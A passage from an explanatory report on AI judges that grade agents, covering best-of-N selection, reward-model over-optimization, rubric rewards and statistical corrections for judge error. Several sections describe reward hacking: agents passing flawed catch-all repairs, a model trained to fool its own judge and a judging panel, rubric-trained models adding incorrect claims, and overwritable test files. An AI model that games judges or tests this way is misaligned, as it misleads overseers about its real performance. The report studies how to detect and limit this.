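A judge can also become less accurate, without being changed, when a team uses its scores to choose among an agent's attempts or to train the agent. Both methods favour work that scores highly, whether because it is good or because the judge missed its flaws. An error rate measured on the agent's ordinary work may therefore be far too low for the chosen attempts or the trained agent's work.

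### Choosing among several attempts

Suppose the web shop's agent attempts each repair several times and the shop keeps the attempt the judge scores highest, a method called best-of-N selection. Suppose also that half of all attempts are right and that the judge passes every right attempt and 10% of the wrong ones.

If the judge's errors are random, every wrong attempt has the same 10% chance of passing, and the shop picks at random among those that pass. Out of 100 attempts, 50 right ones and 5 wrong ones pass, so at most 50 of every 55 chosen repairs, or 91%, are right. Extra attempts make it more likely that at least one passes, but they can't raise the share of right repairs above 91%.

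Now suppose the errors all come from one kind of wrong repair, such as agent B's catch-all with a confident note. These repairs make up 5% of all attempts, so the false-pass rate is still 10% of wrong attempts, but the judge scores them above the right ones. The shop gets a right repair only if none of the N attempts is of this kind and at least one is right:

share of chosen repairs that are right = 0.95ᴺ − 0.45ᴺ.

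| Attempts per repair | Random errors | Errors from one kind of repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 87% | 77% |
| 16 | 91% | 44% |
| 64 | 91% | 4% |

With 64 attempts, there is a 96% chance that at least one is a catch-all, in which case the judge picks it. If the judge gave catch-alls the same score as correct repairs, the results would match the middle column, so the harm comes from scoring them higher. A test on ordinary attempts would find the same false-pass rate in both cases, so the shop has to check the winning repairs to tell the two cases apart.

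Training can do more damage than selection because the agent learns to produce more of whatever scored well. Catch-alls that start as 5% of attempts could become the majority.

### The over-optimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* using reward models, which are language models trained on preferences to output a score. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized answers for the smaller models' scores, and then scored those answers with the large model.

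The large model's score, treated as the true one, first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to it for each method:

best-of-N: true score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning here means training a model to earn a higher reward. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's. For best-of-N, d² = log N − (N − 1)/N. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly it shrinks. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at 1.0 with about 150 attempts and falls to 0.66 with 60,000.

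Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more preference data also helped. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to errors on outputs unlike those the reward model had seen in training. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better, for instance, and keep favoring length well past the point where that stops being true. Independent noise can't explain the fall, because it would only slow the rise in true quality. If noise varies as much as true quality does, about half of any gain in score is real.

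These were GPT-3-era models, but the pattern has reappeared since. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) takes the curve used for reinforcement learning and fits it to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

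Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. It grows roughly with

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization can't add to the gain and may reduce it. More data raises the limit very slowly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. Their experiments, with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 attempts per prompt, fitted the predicted dependence on data closely. A 70-billion-parameter reward model again stood in for people.

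### Good agreement overall, poor choices

A judge can also fail at selection because it can't tell the candidates apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 (the August 2025 version) score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

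The overall correlation combines a judge's ability to tell easy prompts from hard ones with its ability to rank answers to the same prompt. A judge that gives every repair of an easy bug 9 points and every repair of a hard bug 4 may correlate well with true quality, but it can't choose between two repairs of the same bug. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the judge's correlation was only 0.27. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the others.

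Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, so two thirds of the pairs tied. When Landesberg had it compare two answers directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it scored the same pairs separately. But in a stricter test with four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring.

Stronger judges can be much better at selection. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the possible improvement and Llama 3.3 70B achieved 19%. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality.

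Selecting whole agent runs is probably harder. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, found that judges were less accurate at picking the one verified run from a group than at comparing it with a single flawed run. Accuracy dropped most when the judges had to compare long trajectories. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because a judge that is right on 90% of pairs, with independent errors, would prefer the verified run to all four flawed runs in a group of five only 66% of the time.

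*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) compared a judge's choices with a deterministic measure. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted pictures of tables into HTML, then scored and revised each result seven times. The measure scored every version from 0 to 1 against a reference table.

On 476 financial tables, choosing the version with the highest judge score lowered the average by 0.006 to 0.018 compared with keeping the first version, depending on how Kim broke ties. Always choosing the best version would have raised it by 0.019. On 272 tables from more varied documents, the judge's choices raised the average by 0.005 to 0.007, out of a possible 0.026. The judge gave both versions the same score in 38% to 49% of pairs whose versions differed.

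The judge's criticism doesn't seem to have caused the decline on the financial tables. On 99 of them, quality fell just as much when the model revised its work without specific feedback. Some of the decline also reflects a difference in convention. The judge favored section labels in merged header cells, while the reference tables kept them in ordinary cells. A reader might not mind either way, but Kim didn't ask people to rate the tables.

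Kim also tried five other generators on 100 tables each. For one whose first version was poor, revision raised the score by about 0.09, and the judge's choices beat random ones no matter how Kim broke ties.

### Training on a judge's verdict

The judge in Kim's experiment gave too weak a signal to be useful, but a signal can also be strong and wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school maths problems. The model judged its own answers without reference solutions, and its verdicts were the reward. Zhou also stopped it from reasoning before it answered, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers to exploit.

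After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy fell from 21% to 20%. Zhou then repeated the training with a deterministic check of the final answer as the reward. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy barely changed. The judge's verdicts, rather than the training method, therefore caused the inflation.

The formula for the observed pass rate gives this gap as (1 − p)q − pf, where p is the true accuracy, q the share of wrong answers the judge passes and f the share of right ones it fails. Training raised q from 65% to 91%. The gap can't exceed 1 − p even if the judge passes every wrong answer, so the score of an agent that is usually right can't be inflated much. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy before training was 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points. Zhou found no inflation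 on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions where the model started at 89%. With Gemma 3 12B as both agent and judge, three of five training runs showed inflation.

Adding judges didn't solve the problem. After training, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that all had to agree still passed 55% of the wrong answers in the best of three runs. When Zhou used the panel as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges. A larger Qwen judge not used in training then passed 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

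Selection alone had a similar effect on code. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and acted as its own judge in choosing among them. Increasing the number of programs from one to 16 raised the share of chosen programs that passed the unit tests only from 27% to 29%, but the gap between the judge's pass rate and the tests' pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

Having the judge write down its own answer before assessing the agent's did work. On the maths problems, the judge then passed about 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt told it to recompute the answer. In a related version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the agent's answer. When used as a training reward, that version passed none of roughly 380 wrong answers.

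Committing to an answer first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On the programming tasks, it helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made the 1.7-billion-parameter one worse. The method also requires a final answer that can be compared, which many agent tasks don't have.

### Rubrics as rewards

For open-ended tasks, developers often base the reward on a rubric, so the score depends on both the judge and the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers using the same rubrics.

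With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Early in the medical training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and by the end it rejected 65%. The judge often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, an error that Peng and colleagues also found in judges of agent work. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected didn't grow, staying between 15% and 21%.

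HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, showed the same difference. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

But a better judge couldn't fix flaws in the rubrics. On the medical questions, panel judges with the rubric preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original on 86% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The model had learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect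 ones. No people compared the two models' answers, so the evidence that quality fell also comes from AI judges.

Adding up rubric points can create a similar weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. If the shop gave three points for fixing the crash and one each for four features of the note, a good note on a failed repair would outscore a working repair with no note, four points to three.

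Rubrics written by a model can also reward a false answer outright. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that the supplied evidence can't answer, so an honest response has to say so. One question asks for the exact probability that a drug prevents infection, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks for 0.0%. An answer claiming this figure scored 100, and an honest one scored 36.

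Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such questions. Claude Opus 5 then tried to write a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as the honest one, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. It succeeded on 8% of the questions with the rubrics Opus 5 wrote and on 26% with those GPT-5.4-mini wrote. On 45 harder questions, it succeeded on 36% to 98%, but it never succeeded when the rubrics followed a prepared statement of what the evidence did and didn't support.

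Those percentages depend heavily on which model decides that an answer is dishonest. On one set of 45 rubrics and answers, the success rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the judge, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Qin and colleagues also gave the attacker the rubric and told it to aim for a high score. A model in training usually doesn't see the rubric and has to find such answers by trial and error, so the percentages don't estimate how often training would go wrong.

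### Runs where the gains held up

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that cheap judges can work. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with rubric rewards from up to twelve judges. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then graded the trained models' answers to other questions. On average, models trained with Gemma 4 26B scored one point out of 100 lower than those trained with the best judge, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133 with Opus 4.6.

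Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, so a team choosing in advance might not choose as well. An even cheaper option was 2.7 points behind on average, and on one set of medical questions it achieved less than half of the available improvement.

Agreement with the stronger judges helped identify very poor judges, but it didn't reliably rank the rest. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had almost the same agreement score, about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet Gemma was among the best judges to train with, while Qwen3 8B trained on its own verdicts ended up worse than it was before training. Self-grading may be the reason, as in Zhou's experiment, but Plesner and colleagues didn't test the cause.

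Their results agree with the first half of Mahmoud and colleagues' finding, that gains can carry over to stronger judges if the training judge is good enough. They can't settle the second half, because the final graders used the same kind of rubric as the training judges. A model that had learned to write long, complete but less accurate answers might still have scored well.

A benchmark with fixed answers is a more independent test. According to Qin and colleagues, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that training with rubrics improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, by up to 7% compared with training on a judge's overall ratings. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining deterministic rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones did better than using either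 alone.

Across these experiments, gains were more likely to be real when the judge could do the task itself, when the agent was already right most of the time, and when the rubric penalized errors as well as rewarding content. The amount of training also matters. In the GPT-4o-mini run, the model improved on HealthBench until about step 200, so stopping there would have kept the gain. But the judge's score was still rising near the end, so it didn't show that training should stop. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect this problem. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from another model family regrades the answers to a separate set of questions, and a widening gap between the two judges' scores is a warning.

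### Gaming a deterministic check

Agents can exploit deterministic checks too, as SWE-Lancer's overwritable test files showed. Zhou's check of final answers held up in training, but a single number leaves little to exploit compared with a test suite. The shop's test passes agent B's catch-all every time, so training on that test would reward the catch-all as much as agent A's proper repair.

The shop's test gives only a pass or a fail, so B's repair can tie with A's but can't beat it. If the shop picks at random among passing repairs, more attempts won't raise the share of catch-alls among them. A judge that gives scores can rank B's repair first, and then more attempts make the result worse. A pass-or-fail test doesn't give the same protection in training, because an agent may find catch-alls easier to learn than proper repairs.

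A gap in a test is also easier to close once someone finds it. The shop can add a test basket containing an item without a price, and every catch-all that charges nothing for that item will fail, however good the note is. It can also rerun the new test on all its stored repairs. A judge's errors are harder to isolate. The wrong answers that fooled Zhou's judges were neatly formatted and shorter on average than before training, so a simple filter for padding or odd formatting wouldn't have caught them.

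## Using a judge with a small set of gold labels

A team that knows how often its judge errs can correct an agent's average score for those errors, even if the judge is quite inaccurate. The team needs gold labels for some of the runs to measure the errors. The judge is useful only if it helps the team estimate the score more precisely than those labels alone would, and for the strongest agents the improvement is often small.

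### Correcting for known error rates

As before, let p be the agent's true pass rate and q the share of wrong runs that the judge passes. Let t be the share of right runs that it passes. Then

observed pass rate = p × t + (1 − p) × q,

and solving for p gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − q) / (t − q).

Suppose a judge passes 80% of an agent's runs, and gold labels show that it accepts 98% of correct runs and 50% of incorrect ones. The true pass rate is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50) = 62.5%. The formula uses the false-pass rate as a share of incorrect runs, not of all runs. This judge's false passes make up 19% of all runs, and using 0.19 in place of 0.50 would give an incorrect pass rate of 77%.

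Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to correct for errors in diagnostic tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges and add a confidence interval. They also show that a judge's raw score overstates an agent's success if the true pass rate is below q / (q + 1 − t) and understates it if the true rate is above that threshold. For the judge in the example, the threshold is 96%, so the raw score is too high for almost every agent. For a judge that passes 30% of wrong runs and fails 10% of right ones, the threshold is 75%.

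The denominator, t − q, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes right and wrong runs equally often. Dividing by J also magnifies random error. A J of 0.48 multiplies the sampling variance of the judged pass rate by 1/0.48², or about 4.3. For Im's GPT-4.1-mini judge, which passed about 92% of wrong runs, J is about 0.04 and the variance is multiplied by about 500.

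The error rates are estimates too, which adds more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[o(1 − o)/N + (1 − p)² × q(1 − q)/n₀ + p² × t(1 − t)/n₁] / (t − q)²,

where o is the observed pass rate, N is the number of judged runs, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of wrong and right runs with gold labels. Suppose the judge in the example grades 10,000 runs and people label another 200, of which 125 are right and 75 wrong. The corrected pass rate then has a 95% margin of error of 9.5 percentage points. If the team ignored the judge and averaged the 200 gold labels, the margin would be only 6.7 points.

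The correction does worse because it uses the labelled runs only to measure the judge and ignores that 125 of the 200 were right, which is direct evidence about the agent. Lee and colleagues identify the combinations of error rates for which the correction beats gold labels alone. They also suggest labelling more of whichever kind of run contributes most to the uncertainty. In this example, those are the runs the agent got wrong, so the advice helps only if the team can find such runs before anyone labels them.

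### When the error rates don't carry over

The correction still works if the share of right runs changes. If the agent improves until 80% of its runs are right, the same judge passes 88.4% of all runs, and the formula returns 80%. But the correction needs t and q to stay the same, and they will probably differ between agents. For example, a judge may share one agent's misconceptions but not another's, or one agent may write more persuasive notes.

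Suppose agent X is right on 62.5% of runs and agent Y on 55%. The judge passes 98% of each agent's correct runs, but it passes 50% of X's wrong runs and 70% of Y's. It therefore passes 80% of X's runs and 85.4% of Y's, putting the worse agent ahead by 5.4 points. If the team corrects both scores with the error rates it measured on X, X's score becomes 62.5% and Y's becomes 73.8%, so Y's false lead grows to 11.3 points. The correction divides by J, the pass rate for correct runs minus the pass rate for wrong runs, which is 0.48 for X. Dividing by such a small number magnifies the mistake just as it magnifies random error.

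*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. Two judges graded responses from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. The table shows J for each combination of judge and model.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
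| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma 3's answers. Mistral Large comes from a different company than Gemma 3, so similarity between judge and model can't fully explain this. A biology comparison that used the same judge error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. In simulations where the true gap was five points and J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared error rates gave worse estimates than no correction.

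Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. That check uses up many of the labels that sharing was meant to save. It can also give false reassurance, because with few labels the interval for the difference is wide and often includes zero.

Training an agent on a judge's verdicts can also change the judge's error rates. In Zhou's experiment, the judge passed a much larger share of wrong answers after training, so a correction based on earlier error rates would have been far off. Replacing the judge is less of a problem, because the gold labels remain valid. The team can have the new judge regrade the labelled runs and compute its error rates without collecting more human labels.

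### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, avoids assumptions about error rates by estimating the judge's average error directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. For an agent's pass rate, the estimate is

average verdict on the unlabelled runs + average of (gold label − verdict) on the labelled runs,

where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 unlabelled runs. On 200 labelled runs, it passes 79% and people pass 62%. The judge is 17 points too generous on the labelled runs, so the estimate is 80% − 17% = 63%.

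PPI is unbiased whatever the judge's errors, as long as the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs in question. Its variance is roughly

variance of the verdicts / N + variance of (gold label − verdict) / n,

where N is the number of unlabelled runs and n the number of labelled ones. With many judged runs, the first term almost disappears. The second is small if the judge is usually right or usually makes the same error. For a poor judge it can exceed the variance of the gold labels, and then PPI is worse than the labels alone.

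A refined version, PPI++, prevents this by adding the PPI estimate, weighted by λ, to the plain average of the gold labels, weighted by 1 − λ. The best λ is close to 0 if the verdicts carry almost no information, and about 0.7 for the judge in the example. The table applies the published variance formulas to that judge, with 10,000 judged runs and 200 labelled ones.

| Method | Expected result (truth: 62.5%) | 95% margin of error, in points |
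|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 80% | 0.8 |
| Gold labels only | 62.5% | 6.7 |
| Error-rate correction | 62.5% | 9.5 |
| PPI | 62.5% | 5.8 |
| PPI++ | 62.5% | 5.5 |

The raw pass rate has by far the smallest margin of error but is wrong by 17.5 points. Grading more runs would only make the team more confident in the wrong number. PPI++ makes 200 gold labels as informative as about 300 would be without a judge. That is a useful reduction in human labeling, but people still have to do most of it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares these methods more generally and, according to Fiedler, also finds PPI++ more efficient than the error-rate correction.

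Unlike the error-rate correction, PPI goes wrong if a team reuses old labels after the agent's accuracy changes. If the agent improves to 80% right, PPI subtracts the old average error of 17.5 points from the new observed rate of 88.4% and gets 70.9%. This estimate is too low because the judge's average error has shrunk, as there are fewer wrong runs for it to pass. Teams using PPI therefore need fresh labels for each agent they compare. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ with separate labels for each model remained accurate even when the judge's error rates differed between models.

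### Working with bounds on the judge's errors

A team that knows the judge's error rates only roughly can still estimate a range for the true pass rate. If the judge passes 80% of all runs and 98% of correct ones, and the team is confident that it passes between 40% and 60% of incorrect ones, the true pass rate must be between 53% and 69%. That may be enough to reject an agent that needs to be right 75% of the time.

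Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine such bounds with gold labels. Each labelled run falls into one of four groups, with these probabilities:

- right and passed: p × t
- right and failed: p × (1 − t)
- wrong and passed: (1 − p) × q
- wrong and failed: (1 − p) × (1 − q)

An unlabelled run has only the judge's verdict, which is a pass with probability p × t + (1 − p) × q. The method finds the values of p, t and q that make all the observed results most probable, while keeping t and q within the bounds so that a few unusual labels can't push the error rates to implausible values.

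Shen and colleagues set the bounds from the labelled runs, using 75% intervals. If the judge passed 10 of 20 wrong runs, q would have to lie between about 38% and 62%. The intervals narrow as labels accumulate. They miss the true rate about a quarter of the time, so the method introduces some bias but reduces random variation. When an agent rarely fails, a wrong bound on how often the judge fails right runs distorts the estimate most.

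In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more gold labels. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately increased the reduction to about 30% when labels were scarce. The judges were Llama models from 2024. The mathematical analysis covers fixed values of t and q rather than intervals estimated from the same data.

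A team can also choose which items people label instead of picking them at random. Metric Match, proposed by Unell and colleagues, does this to estimate how well a judge agrees with people. Several other AI models grade every item. The method then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one on which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the full collection. People label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the estimation error by 18.7% compared with random selection, and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. The method works only if a subset that is typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people. The gains apply to agreement coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha, not to an agent's pass rate.

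### Why a judge often saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such correction can save. The gold labels and the verdicts must both be pass or fail, and the labelled runs must be a random sample. The estimate must be unbiased and use only labels and verdicts, not the content of the tasks. Let b be the agent's true pass rate and A the share of runs on which the judge agrees with the gold label. If

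0.5 ≤ A ≤ b,

then a judge can at best make each gold label worth two, however many runs it grades.

The proof has two parts. It first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no method of this kind can beat PPI++ with the best λ. With unlimited judged runs, that method makes each gold label worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the gold labels. The second part searches all the error rates that the condition allows and finds that ρ² is never above one half.

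An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose an agent gets 950 of 1,000 runs right. If the judge is no more accurate than the agent, it makes at least 50 errors. The most useful judge with 50 errors fails all 50 wrong runs and 50 right ones. All 900 runs it passes are right, but each of the 100 it fails is equally likely to be right or wrong. The judge therefore reduces the variance per run from 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, so each gold label is worth 1.9 labels without the judge. This number approaches 2 as the agent's accuracy approaches 100%.

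A judge that passes all 1,000 runs also makes 50 errors and agrees with the gold labels 95% of the time, but it saves nothing. So even very high agreement doesn't guarantee any saving.

The limit rises if the judge is more accurate than the agent. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the agent, where ε is below 1, each gold label can be worth at most 2/ε labels. For example, if the judge errs a fifth as often as the agent, each label could be worth up to ten labels. In the earlier example, where the judge errs on 20% of runs and the agent on 37.5%, the limit is 3.75, but the actual value is about 1.5.

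Dorner and colleagues measured how much a judge could reduce the number of gold labels needed, using exam questions, chat answers, and models from 2023 and 2024. With pass-or-fail verdicts from the judge, each gold label was worth less than two gold labels used alone, and often much less than two, except when the strongest models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little.

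### What this means for the strongest agents

The theorem is about accuracy rather than particular models, so it applies to current judges as much as to those from 2024. A developer testing its newest agent may have no stronger model to use as the judge. If the judge is no better at grading the tasks than the agent is at doing them, the developer still needs at least half the gold labels it would need without a judge. For example, if the agent is right on 95% of runs, the judge must err on fewer than 5% to reduce the gold labels needed by more than half.

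Uncorrected scores are riskier still. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each agent's answers with its own. If several newer agents correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong, the judge marks those extra correct answers as errors and ranks the agents in exactly the reverse order. More generally, Dorner and colleagues show that a judge agreeing with gold labels on 85% of runs may overstate one agent's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. By itself, that level of agreement therefore guarantees the right order only for agents whose true scores are more than 30 points apart.

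The limit doesn't apply if checking the work is easier than doing it, because a judge can then be more accurate than the agent. In the web shop, an agent may need many steps to find out why the checkout crashes, but a judge that can run the code only needs to open a basket containing an item without a price to expose agent B's catch-all. A reference solution or a precise criterion can also make the work easier to check. In the study by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 judged single criteria for coding trajectories with a balanced accuracy of 89.4%. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, a judge that accurate makes each gold label worth between 2.6 and 4.7 labels if half the criteria are met. That helps to estimate how many criteria an agent meets, though not necessarily how many whole runs succeed.

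In Im's airline tasks, judging the agent's work wasn't much easier than doing it, because the judge had to apply the same policy to the same booking. Based on Im's error rates, 100 gold labels combined with GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts would be about as useful as 101 gold labels alone. With verdicts from GPT-5.6 Sol, which graded without the policy, they would be about as useful as 128.

Judges can also save more gold labels when the agent is weak. A company that deploys a small, cheap model can use a much stronger one to grade it, and the judge may then make far fewer errors than the agent.

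### Averages can be corrected, single verdicts can't

All these methods correct an average. The table shows the expected result when the judge that passes 98% of right runs and 50% of wrong ones grades 10,000 runs, of which 62.5% are right.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 6,125 | 1,875 | 77% |
| **Judge fails** | 125 | 1,875 | 6% |

The correction shows that about 1,875 of the 8,000 passed runs are wrong, but not which ones. If these runs are repairs and the shop installs every one that passes, about 23% of the installed repairs will be faulty. More gold labels would make the estimate of the agent's success rate more precise, but they wouldn't change the judge's verdicts or reduce that share. A corrected average also doesn't help with best-of-N selection or training, because both depend on the scores of individual attempts.

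The correction can also show that the judge's old error rates don't apply to a new agent. If this judge passed only 45% of the new agent's runs, the formula would give a true pass rate of −10%. Sampling error can push a result slightly below zero, but with thousands of runs it is too small to explain a figure that low.

### Testing whether a judge may replace a human rater

If individual verdicts matter and people would otherwise provide them, it makes sense to compare the judge with one of those people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for this comparison, which requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

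The test sets aside one rater at a time and treats the others as the standard. For each item, it compares how closely the judge and the absent rater match the remaining raters. It then calculates the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the absent rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats that rater if

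judge's share > rater's share − ε

by more than chance would explain. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose the judge does at least as well as one expert on 80 of 100 items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85. The expert is slightly better, but the gap of 0.05 is well below the allowance of 0.2, so the judge counts as beating this expert. The researcher repeats the comparison for every expert, corrects for the number of tests, and calculates the winning rate ω, the share of experts the judge beats. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

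A pass therefore means that the judge is an acceptable substitute given its cost, though it may not be as good as a person. It may also be wrong, because the test compares it with the other raters' opinions. If all the raters miss the same kind of error, a judge that misses it too will do well. Calderon and colleagues warn against choosing weak raters to make a judge look good. A judge may also fail because the raters disagree too much with each other.

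Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With a basic prompt, none passed on MT-Bench, the benchmark Zheng and colleagues had used to argue that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. MT-Bench has only about two raters per item, so the standard was usually one person's opinion. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but did poorly on shape.

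### A judge that passed on people's work and failed on a model's

Nagl and colleagues applied the test to BenGER, their benchmark of German law exams. Three of five reviewers and the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded each of 45 solutions without knowing who had written it. The person who had set each exam task also graded the solutions.

On solutions written by people, the judge beat three of the five reviewers, so its ω was 0.60 and it passed. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored 0.60, but four other judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.40 or less and failed.

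Nagl and colleagues also ran the test with the task-setter's grade as the standard. GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate was again 0.60 on solutions by people, but it was 0.00 on solutions by language models. The winning rate dropped for all six judges. The correlation between GPT-5.4-mini's scores and the reviewers' was also lower on the models' solutions, at 0.64 compared with 0.76. Across all 45 solutions, this judge's average score almost exactly matched the reviewers', which hid its weakness on the models' solutions.

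The test results are tentative. Only 15 of the solutions came from a model working alone, and each reviewer graded about nine of them, far fewer than the 50 to 100 that Calderon and colleagues recommend. With so few items, even a good judge can fail because the test can't rule out chance. The pass is uncertain too, since the 95% interval for the judge's winning rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95. The lower correlation is some evidence that the judge was worse on model-written work, though it comes from the same small sample.

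If the drop is real, a judge tested only on human work could be much less reliable when it grades agents. One possible reason is that language models write fluently even when their reasoning is poor. Nagl and colleagues found that long but shallow answers were a typical fault of the strongest models.

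## Hybrid designs and reports from deployed systems

A team can't tell which of an AI judge's verdicts are wrong, but it can limit how much depends on each one. Many teams do this with a hybrid design, in which programs, AI judges and people each make some of the decisions. Most of the evidence on these designs comes from the people who built them.

### What follows from a wrong verdict

A judge has a low-stakes role if a wrong verdict does little harm and someone can reverse it. If the web shop's judge picks out repairs for a maintainer to read, wrongly flagging agent A's repair wastes a few minutes of the maintainer's time. If the same judge decides which repairs go live, one false pass for agent B's catch-all lets customers take unpriced items without paying. Diagnosing failed runs and sorting drafts are usually low-stakes roles. Approving a release, setting a training reward and publishing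 a score are not, because other decisions build on the verdict and nobody may look at the work again.

Using an AI judge to flag runs for review is riskier than it looks, because a bad run that the judge doesn't flag may never reach a reviewer. A false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time, but missed runs are low-stakes only if the team has another way to find them, such as reading a random sample of unflagged runs.

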